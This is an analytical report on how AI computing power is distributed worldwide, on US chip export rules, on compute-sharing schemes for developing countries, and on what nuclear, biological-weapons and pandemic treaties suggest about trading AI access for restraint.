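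Epoch counts chips mainly from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that this works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. It adds that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% by performance, because it relies on weaker chips, so a simple count would overstate its computing power.

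A country that hosts AI compute does not necessarily own it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of those chips are outside the United States, so a data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company.

The figures for poor countries are cruder. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report, warns that its findings are only indicative, because companies guard such information and governments have no common way of reporting it. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* describes how Oxford researchers instead read the customer websites of nine large cloud providers to see where each offered AI chips. The table gives results from the World Bank, the Oxford team and, in the last row, Hung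 and colleagues.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that rent space to several customers, by electrical capacity | June 2025 | High-income countries 77%, upper-middle 18%, lower-middle 5%, low-income under 0.1% |
| The 500 most powerful listed supercomputers, by capacity | June 2025 | High-income countries 97%, middle-income countries other than China and India 1% |
| Countries where a large cloud provider offers AI chips | 2025 | 32 have at least one site, more than 150 have none |
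| Share of all AI computing capacity | 2026 | Africa and Latin America together about 3% |

All of these measures are imperfect. Many of the data centres in the first row do ordinary computing. The list of 500 supercomputers omits most of the private clusters that AI companies use, because owners choose whether to submit their machines. The Oxford count would miss a university's own machines. But although the measures have different faults, they all show very little computing power in Africa and Latin America, which have more than a quarter of the world's people.

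### Why compute is harder to share than weights

Sadki (2026) argues in *You cannot download a data centre* that owning the hardware is probably out of reach for most developing countries, though they can still control their own models. Unlike a downloaded file, a chip in Nairobi is unavailable to anyone in Texas, so developing countries must compete for chips with very rich American buyers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that demand still exceeds supply. Buyers also have to pay for electricity, cooling and, after a few years, new chips.

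Governments can count chips but not copies of a file, though smuggling makes the chip count inexact. Epoch estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, was smuggled to China through 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

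A supplier can switch off compute that it rents out, which makes sharing safer but also makes the customer easier to pressure. Chips that a country has bought and installed will usually keep working through a diplomatic dispute, although the country may not be able to replace them.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to ration advanced chips across the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, published the scheme as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, and then made exceptions that depended on the destination. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) sets out the details:

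- Buyers from 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips without a licence if they met certain conditions.
- For China and other places under a US arms embargo, and for Macau, BIS would presume that it should refuse.
- Every other country had a limit on the chips it could import under licence from 2025 to 2027, and could double it by giving the US government certain assurances.

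BIS set the limit at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit was about 50,000 H100s. It was the same for every country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had the same allowance as Estonia, with 1.4 million. Most poor countries could not have afforded anything like 50,000 chips, so the limit hardly mattered to them, but it did constrain India, Brazil and Malaysia.

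Small orders did not count against a country's allowance, up to a limit of 26.9 million units, or about 1,700 H100s, per buyer each year. American cloud companies could apply for a general approval to build data centres abroad, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the favoured group.

The rule also controlled model weights. Exporting a closed model's weights required a licence if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and BIS would normally refuse one to a recipient from outside the 18 countries. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open one. So a developing country could have used an American company's best model as a service but could not have kept a copy.

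Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

### US chip policy now

Over the next year and a half, US policy changed country by country. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China. Under one condition, a seller could ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to US customers. In July BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates, and companies it had approved there, licence-free access to advanced chips. The UAE is rich and was investing heavily in AI, so this did nothing for the countries with the fewest chips.

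A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on weights, and restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. It also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thought chips might reach China through them. American companies building in those five countries can qualify for an exemption.

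The November rule also covers renting. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of computing power, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, before the rule, companies barred from buying the chips could legally rent them in a third country. BIS says the rule aims to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions.

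There is good evidence that Chinese firms get around export controls on AI chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. One nominally Singaporean company bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

The exemption for American companies is harder to defend. A university in Jakarta now needs a licence for chips that an American cloud company can install in the same city without one. BIS may well find American owners easier to supervise, but the exemption pushes Indonesians towards renting from them. Kenya is on none of the lists, so a Kenyan university's main difficulty is the price.

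### How far would a thousand chips go?

Suppose a developing country manages to buy 1,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. Together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ a year. Reaching the 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about eight years.

| Job | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips |
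|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model of 70 billion weights on a billion word fragments | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 minutes |
| Train AlphaFold2 (final run) | at most 7.5 × 10²¹ | 5 hours |
| Train a model at 10²³ operations | 10²³ | 3 days |
| Train DeepSeek-V3 (final run) | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| Reach the 2025 rule's threshold | 10²⁶ | 8 years |

The last row shows that a country can't compete in frontier training with 1,000 chips. Its model would be out of date long before it was finished. The country would do better to wait. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, as in the estimate Kembery cites, the country could wait about two years and then train a model of the same ability in one more year. That assumes the better methods become public, and by then the leading companies would have moved on. With the diffusion rule's full allowance of 50,000 chips in one place,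 the same training would take 58 days. The country limit would therefore have allowed a model of that size, but training it with the chips from a single small order would have been very slow.

The rest of the table is more encouraging. AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, contributed to a Nobel Prize. According to Hung and colleagues, training it took 128 cores of Google's own chips for 11 days. They say few researchers can get this much computing power, which is fair for an ordinary laboratory, but a national cluster of 1,000 modern chips could do the training in an afternoon. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of training a model with 10²³ operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which a research ministry could afford. The training times above cover only the final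 run, and developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments that fail. The most expensive requirement may be people who know which experiments to try.

Running an existing model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per word fragment. Chips are much less efficient at this than at training, but even at a tenth of the earlier speed, the cluster could produce about 25 billion fragments a day. That is enough for 49 million answers of a few hundred words, or one a day for everyone in a country with nearly as many people as Kenya. But an AI agent may use a million fragments on a long task, and the cluster could complete only about 25,000 such tasks a day. That is a small number for a country that wants AI to do much of its office work.

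Chip controls are much better at slowing frontier training than at preventing misuse. A criminal can easily rent the small amount of compute needed to strip an open model's safeguards, so a government gains little safety by keeping 1,000 chips from a university. The diffusion rule's exemption for small orders was therefore sensible, and better thought out than its country limit.

### Sharing schemes and what they have delivered

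The United Nations has the most ambitious plan but has delivered the least. An advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024. In February 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The target is less than 0.5% of what Carnegie expected the big American companies to spend on computing clusters that year. In September, Hung and colleagues still described such financing as something global dialogues on AI were considering.

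India has gone furthest by paying for its own computing power. Its government subsidises a pool of processors that private cloud companies own and run, and that Indian researchers and startups can rent. Hung and colleagues put the pool at roughly 18,000 processors, which was about its size in early 2025, but by the end of that year the government was reporting more than 38,000, rented at an average of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. One startup, Sarvam, received 4,096 processors and in early 2026 presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, designed for Indian languages. It is too early to say how many people will choose these models over foreign ones. Few poor countries could copy the scheme, because India has an unusually large supply of engineers and a market big enough to attract cloud companies.

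Several countries could share one data centre instead. Canada, Britain and African universities support the Africa Compute Initiative, which Hung and colleagues call an early step. Cassava Technologies, an African-owned company, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and up to 12,000 more there and in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Cassava is a business, so its customers still need funds to pay for access. The World Bank recommends subsidies for researchers and small firms. It also recommends regional data centres, partly because local demand is often too small to support one in each country. The host country would gain some power over its neighbours, who might reasonably want a treaty to limit it.

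Donated cloud credit is the quickest kind of help, since a researcher can start using it the same week, and it costs the donor little if the chips would otherwise be idle. Google's TPU Research Cloud, for example, lends its chips free to selected researchers for a limited time and asks them to share what they learn. But credit expires, and a team that has built everything on one company's system may then have to pay that company's prices. The World Bank lists this lock-in among the drawbacks of cloud computing, along with charges for moving large amounts of data out.

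Companies also give away finished services. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of a paid version of ChatGPT. The offer probably reached more people than any scheme to provide computing power has. But OpenAI obviously wanted to win customers, and it chose the country and the end date, so a health ministry could not plan a service around such an offer.

### Is compute the wrong thing to ask for?

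Many development specialists think poor countries should worry less about owning compute and more about using AI at all. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, Grigorian (2026) writes that public debt leaves these governments little money for costly AI industrial policies, whose full cost they often measure badly. Grigorian thinks adoption is within their reach if they govern better and help businesses use the technology. Kapur and Rosenberg likewise think the gap between what AI can do and how people use it matters more than frontier capabilities. Their report for the think tank New America, *Closing the Adoption Gap*, is based on interviews, surveys and case studies.

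Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026) describes power cuts several times a day and internet connections that cost over a quarter of a month's salary. A clinic with these problems gains nothing from a national computing cluster it can't reach. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends adapting cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs. The Center for Global Development points out that new infrastructure takes a long time to produce benefits, whereas text messages and voice calls already work on the phones people have.

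ORF America's *Grids Will Decide the Global South’s AI Future* treats affordable and reliable electricity as the central constraint. This is a stronger argument against large data centres than small ones. A thousand H100s and their cooling draw about one and a half megawatts, which many weak grids could supply. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A country where grid connections take years would struggle to attract investors in data centres this large, even if its electricity were cheap.

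Proenca (2026) argues in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* that if machines come to do most valuable work, their owners will get most of the income, so poor countries should help their firms acquire AI-enhanced capital. Proenca assumes this change rather than predicting it. Even on that assumption, the argument is about productive machines in general, so a government could follow it by helping factories buy robots while renting all its computing from abroad. *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution*, an essay on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, makes a more direct case for computing power. It urges poorer countries to pool resources and build infrastructure together so that they stay free to develop technology suited to them.

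The June 2026 shutdown of Fable and Mythos is the best reason for wanting some independence. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can't wait two weeks for negotiations in Washington. Sadki defines sovereignty as the ability to choose a supplier, to leave it, and to judge its work. A ministry can do all three without a large data centre, but it needs several possible suppliers, data it can move, and staff who can test a model on local patients. The choice of suppliers is growing. Dhanani (2026) notes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer. China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

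The ministry could also keep a downloaded open model and one eight-chip server for the services it can't do without. On the same assumptions as before, that server could give nearly 400,000 short answers a day. It would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and no foreign government could switch it off. So the disagreement is partly about scale. Those who favour adoption are right about national data centres for most poor countries, but their argument doesn't count against a small reserve.

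### What medicines suggest for compute

Pooled purchasing helped make HIV drugs cheap, and universities or ministries could buy computing time the same way. One negotiator for twenty countries would get better terms than twenty small buyers. An order lasting several years would also give a cloud company a reason to build a regional data centre, much as volume guarantees persuaded Indian manufacturers to make lenacapavir. Governments already have the purchasing power, since public procurement in low- and middle-income countries is about $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. The same article warns of a long record of failed technology purchases and inexperienced vendors, which is another reason for buyers to share the few people who can judge a contract.

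Chip prices are unlikely to fall as far as HIV drug prices did, though, because almost all of the original price of those drugs was the patent holder's margin. Nvidia spends roughly a quarter of its revenue on making its chips, so even selling them at cost would only reduce the price to about a quarter of what it is now. Nvidia also has no competitor ready to undercut it as Cipla undercut the makers of HIV drugs. The World Bank puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 92% in 2023, and while competitors have grown since then, almost all of them depend on the same few factories.

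Tiered prices are also harder to arrange for chips than for drugs. A drug company that sells a cheap pill to someone who could never have paid the full price loses almost nothing, because it can make another. While chips are scarce, a discounted chip for Malawi is one that Nvidia could have sold to Microsoft at full price. Discounts would also tempt buyers to resell the chips, as the trade through Malaysia suggests. Computing time suits tiered prices better, because the supplier keeps the chips and can check who is using them. As with HIV drugs, though, basing prices on national income could deny discounts to poor buyers in middle-income countries, such as a small university in Brazil.

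The history of drug manufacturing suggests that developing countries need not rush to build their own data centres, since imported pills were enough to treat millions of Africans with HIV. A national data centre without paying users would be in the same position as Aspen, which had no orders for its Covid-19 vaccine, except that the data centre's chips would lose value every month. India's halt to vaccine exports shows the danger of depending on one country, but local data centres only partly remove that danger, because their owners still have to import the chips. Contracts with suppliers in two or three countries would probably protect a small state better for the same money.

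### How much, and from whom?

The right to science doesn't specify a number of chips, so a country's claim depends on what its people need them for. Patients and students mostly need services, which can run on chips abroad. Scientists have a good claim to enough compute to adapt open models and train specialised ones, because without it they can't take part in much of modern research. The claim to a cluster for frontier training is weak, because it would cost billions that could do far more good elsewhere.

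A reasonable minimum of computing power would not be very expensive. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 1,000 of them cost about $17.5 million a year, or 35 cents a person in a country of 50 million. The UN's $3 billion, if spent only on this, would rent 1,000 chips for each of 57 countries for three years. But $17.5 million would also pay 3,500 nurses $5,000 each, and a poor country's health minister should not have to choose between chips and nurses, so the help needs to come on top of existing aid. A ministry could start by renting a few chips by the hour and add more as people use them, paying attention to what Sadki calls the cost per successful task.

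Each government owes access to computing power first to its own people, and richer states should help those that can't provide it alone. A state that blocks exports has a further responsibility because it is causing part of the shortage. This responsibility is moral, so it applies to the United States whether or not the Covenant does. If BIS won't let a university in Jakarta buy chips freely, it could require the American companies it exempts to reserve some capacity in their Indonesian data centres for local researchers at a reduced price. The companies would still control the chips, so this would add little risk of diversion to China.

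## Can access be exchanged for restraint?

A government that offers a foreign university cheap computing time could ask for something in return, such as a promise not to train hazardous models with it. States have made such exchanges before. In 1968 they promised nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and they later made similar deals over biology and influenza viruses. Poorer countries have generally received less from these deals than they expected.

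### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties and sets different rules for the five that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them (Article I). Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to let inspectors check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use (Article III). Article VI commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament.

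In exchange, Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. All parties must also facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Goodman (2026) explains in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that this obliges any particular supplier to do little. Several countries proposed amendments to guarantee them fuel or the technology to make it, but these failed. The United States told the negotiators that the article would not override patents or export controls, or compel anyone to sell. A country therefore has a liberty to run reactors but a rather weak claim to help with them.

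The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects countries and assists them. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find. Other staff help hospitals offer radiotherapy and governments release sterilised male insects to suppress pests such as screwworm, which attacks livestock. Goodman, who spent 30 years working on nuclear policy at the US State Department, puts the agency's spending on assistance at $2.5 million in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. That increase is about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. But if the agency divided the 2024 spending equally among roughly 150 countries, each would get about $1 million, which might not buy one modern radiotherapy machine.

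Countries that wanted nuclear power stations had to buy them. Six countries used nuclear power in 1968 and 31 do now, and most of that growth came through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. A country did not have to give up nuclear weapons to take part in this trade. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, yet in 2008 the main exporting countries exempted it from their rule against supplying countries without full inspections. Countries that had joined, such as Brazil and South Africa, could fairly ask what they had gained by doing so.

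### Does the right include enrichment?

Most reactors need uranium with a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Fuel makers spin the uranium as a gas in centrifuges until uranium-235 makes up about 3 to 5% of it. The same centrifuges can raise the share to about 90%, which is suitable for a bomb, and enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

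Iran argues that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers every stage of making nuclear fuel, including enrichment. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, calls the text ambiguous and suggests that Iran's reading may not be legally wrong. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) dispute that reading in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, arguing that the treaty never mentions such a right and that attempts to add one failed.

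Those failures show that nobody has to supply a country with centrifuges, but they don't show that the country is forbidden to build its own. Goodman reports that the United States, which drafted the treaty jointly with the Soviet Union, told the other negotiators and its own Senate that enrichment was permissible under inspection. National Review's *There Is No International-Law ‘Right’ to Enrich Uranium* quotes John Kerry, then US secretary of state, who described the position well in 2015 when he said the treaty was "silent" on enrichment and granted no automatic right to it.

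Sokolski and Squassoni are more persuasive about the danger. They cite a 1946 report in which experts from the American bomb programme concluded that inspectors could never reliably prevent the military use of fuel-making. An inspector might notice missing uranium, but a country with working centrifuges could make a bomb within weeks or months, perhaps before other governments could respond. If that is right, enrichment would still be dangerous even where inspection makes it lawful.

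One approach is for suppliers to provide nuclear fuel but keep the centrifuges that enrich it. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable fuel supplies for countries that renounced enrichment, but some countries suspected an attempt to take away their rights. A ministry may be similarly wary of depending on a hosted AI model when it could download the weights. The arrangement can still work. Iran's power station at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, and IAEA inspectors visited it in September 2026.

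The rest of Iran's programme shows how the bargain breaks down. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out nuclear work in secret. The UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in 2006 and imposed sanctions. A 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67%, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later enriched to as much as 60%. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors still had no access to those sites in November 2026 and could not verify what had happened to the near-weapons-grade uranium. Iran said talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks.

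In December, Iran's mission in Vienna said that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument caps enrichment at 3%, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The NPT sets no such cap, but the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching altogether. Britain, France and Germany maintain that those orders came back into force in September 2025, which Iran disputes.

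The dispute also contributed to the failure of the treaty's review conference in May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text up for adoption.

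Countries without nuclear weapons had a different complaint. The five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what delegates cut or weakened, including criticism of expanding arsenals and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The treaty remains in force, but the bargain is hard to sustain when the nuclear-weapon states keep postponing disarmament.

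A country can also accept the help and then withdraw from the treaty. DW points out that a party that withdraws has to notify the Security Council but doesn't need its approval. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It kept the reactor and the expertise it had built up as a member.

### The biological bargain

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a similar bargain. Its parties renounce biological weapons and, in Article X, promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. But the convention has no agency like the IAEA. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections and more organised cooperation, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss hidden weapons work and expose companies' secrets.

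Exporting countries kept coordinating their controls outside the convention. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985, now includes more than 40 governments. They agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, such as large fermenters, that need an export licence. Iran and other developing countries complain that the group, whose members are mostly rich, overrides Article X by deciding in private which parties to the convention may buy these goods. The group's members answer that Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons, so they have to check what they sell.

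Both sides can cite the text because it doesn't specify who decides whether a purchase is peaceful. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters formed after India's 1974 test, faces the same complaint. Goodman sees little empirical evidence that its controls infringe developing countries' rights. That deserves some weight, but a count of refused licences would miss laboratories that never ordered because they expected a refusal. The exporters could at least publish their refusals and let an applicant from a country in good standing ask for a review.

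Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, poorer countries have received mainly training, workshops and visits between laboratories. Since 2011 they have also had a database that matches requests for help with offers. The convention has only a few permanent staff and no large assistance budget, and it has not provided anything as large as a vaccine factory.

### Virus samples in return for vaccines

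For decades countries sent samples of influenza viruses to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories. The network shared suitable strains with vaccine companies, but the supplying countries had no special claim to the vaccines. Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu was killing more people than almost anywhere else, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that Indonesians would be unable to afford or obtain a vaccine made from their own virus.

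Indonesia's refusal was dangerous because scientists could have missed a mutation that let the virus spread between people. But Indonesia's complaint was fair, and unlike most countries that ask for cheaper medicines, it had something richer countries needed.

Four years later WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine company that wants virus material from the network must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it may promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, to reserve at least 10% at affordable prices, or to license its technology. Companies also pay towards the network's running costs, initially a combined $28 million a year.

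Developing countries have used that money to improve laboratories and surveillance. No influenza pandemic has yet tested the promise to supply vaccines. If one does, the contracts should at least work better than donations did in 2009, when WHO had to ask for them after the pandemic began and many doses arrived after the worst had passed.

The framework covers only influenza, so it did not help with Covid-19. It was also designed around physical samples, which companies increasingly don't need. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days. Once anyone could download the sequence, China could no longer have demanded vaccines in exchange for it.

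WHO members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under it, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share. Countries would share samples and sequences in return. The details are left to an annex, which members must adopt before the agreement can open for signature. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

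In May 2026, members gave themselves up to another year to finish the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models. African governments want the countries that supply pathogens to keep control of samples and raw data, with access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both models include binding contracts and a permanent identifier that would let officials trace a virus from the patient's country to whoever uses it.

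The main dispute is over when a user must accept obligations. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes developing countries' demand for contracts that users sign when they get access. The EU and others fear that this would burden researchers who may never sell anything and drive them to other sources. Users could perhaps sign at the start but owe vaccines or money only if they bring a product to market. Developing countries are right to want the contract signed at the start, because they lose their leverage once users have the data.

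Negotiators still disagreed in September about basic matters such as the role of laboratories and databases, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. In November they reaffirmed the May 2027 deadline, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

| Bargain | What poorer countries give | What they have obtained so far |
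|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | $156 million of IAEA help in 2024, and reactors they paid for |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Training, workshops and a database of offers |
| Influenza framework, 2011 | Virus samples | Better laboratories, and vaccine contracts that no pandemic has tested |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Samples and genetic sequences | Nothing yet |

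### Proposals for an AI bargain

People who want a treaty to limit AI often add a promise to share its benefits, usually in much less detail than the limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft that borrows from the NPT. It would ban any AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. States would report where they keep large numbers of advanced chips and negotiate the creation of an agency to inspect them. Article VII would commit states to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI worldwide. It specifies no sum, service or supplier, so it would give a poor country even less to rely on than Article IV of the NPT.

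The limits would also affect poor countries sooner than one might expect from the numbers. The national cluster of 1,000 chips considered earlier, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, would reach the regulated level in about 42 minutes and the banned level in 29 days. Miotti expects the limits to fall as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability has halved every 8.4 months since the draft appeared in November 2023, the ban would now have to start at about 5 × 10²² operations, which the same cluster could reach in less than a day and a half. A country that accepted the limits would give up much of what it could do with its own chips in return for a promise to talk.

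In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, proposed "Chips for Peace", named after the Atoms for Peace programme that spread research reactors in the 1950s. Member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to keep non-members from undercutting members. The proposal is closer to a real exchange because members would control the supply of chips that others want.

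In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, published a draft plan for the United States and China to lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence. The plan would limit AI training and track chips while preserving access to existing safe applications. Preserving access would protect people who already have it, but it wouldn't help those who can't afford the applications now.

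Governments have made looser offers. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that G7 leaders meeting in France in June 2026 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. The talks came within days of the US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Britain or Japan might well qualify as a trusted partner, but most African countries have no obvious way to earn the status. They could exchange restraint for access only if the G7 published conditions that a willing country could meet.

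On the day the summit ended, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation, and invited all countries to join. China first proposed the organisation in July 2025. Chinese companies also offer cheap or free models, so a country can use Chinese AI without promising anything about its own conduct. This makes the Chinese offer attractive, but the offer does very little to obtain restraint.

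At the United Nations in September, developing countries asked mainly for a say in the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, Reuters report carried by Dunya News, 2026). Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, up from five delegations four years earlier. A free subscription would not answer Wagner's complaint, but the influenza framework came closer to doing so, because Indonesia and others helped write the contracts.

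Britain hopes to reach an agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister presented Britain as an honest broker. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government is putting this ahead of its own AI law. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

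- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

None of them promises anyone access or a share of the gains. Burnham did offer other countries the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, which would help a regulator judge the models its hospitals use. Britain can deliver this without asking an American company to give anything away. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both the United States and China. The plan may need developing countries less at first, since few of them could train a frontier model, but it will need them later if such models become cheap to train.

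### How AI differs from uranium and viruses

Restraint is harder to verify in AI than in nuclear programs. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and swab walls for traces of past work. They also know how much missing material would matter, because the IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips can be used to read chest X-rays one day and to look for ways to hack a power station the next, and neither use leaves a residue. Kembery warned in 2024 that small models, and training spread over many sites, could escape rules designed for large clusters.

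Hosting avoids part of this problem, because the supplier can watch how a country uses a rented model. The bigger difficulty is checking the suppliers. The United States and China have most of the computing power, so a treaty that allowed inspections of a cluster in Nairobi but not one in Texas would leave most of the danger unchecked.

States ran most nuclear programmes when they negotiated the NPT, but companies own the leading American AI models. Even if the US signed an access treaty, Anthropic and OpenAI would not have to serve a Kenyan hospital unless Congress passed a law or the companies signed contracts. The influenza framework is a precedent for such contracts, because WHO signs them directly with manufacturers before a pandemic. But vaccine companies signed to get virus samples, and an AI company would need its own incentive, such as public data, government business or permission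 to export. Its home government would also have to promise not to block delivery, or a sudden export restriction could make the contract worthless.

*Falling costs.* Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A $100 million model would then cost $100,000. A country that promises today not to build one couldn't afford it now anyway, but in five years a university or a gang could. Uranium enrichment also became easier, but far more slowly, and a centrifuge plant still takes years to build.

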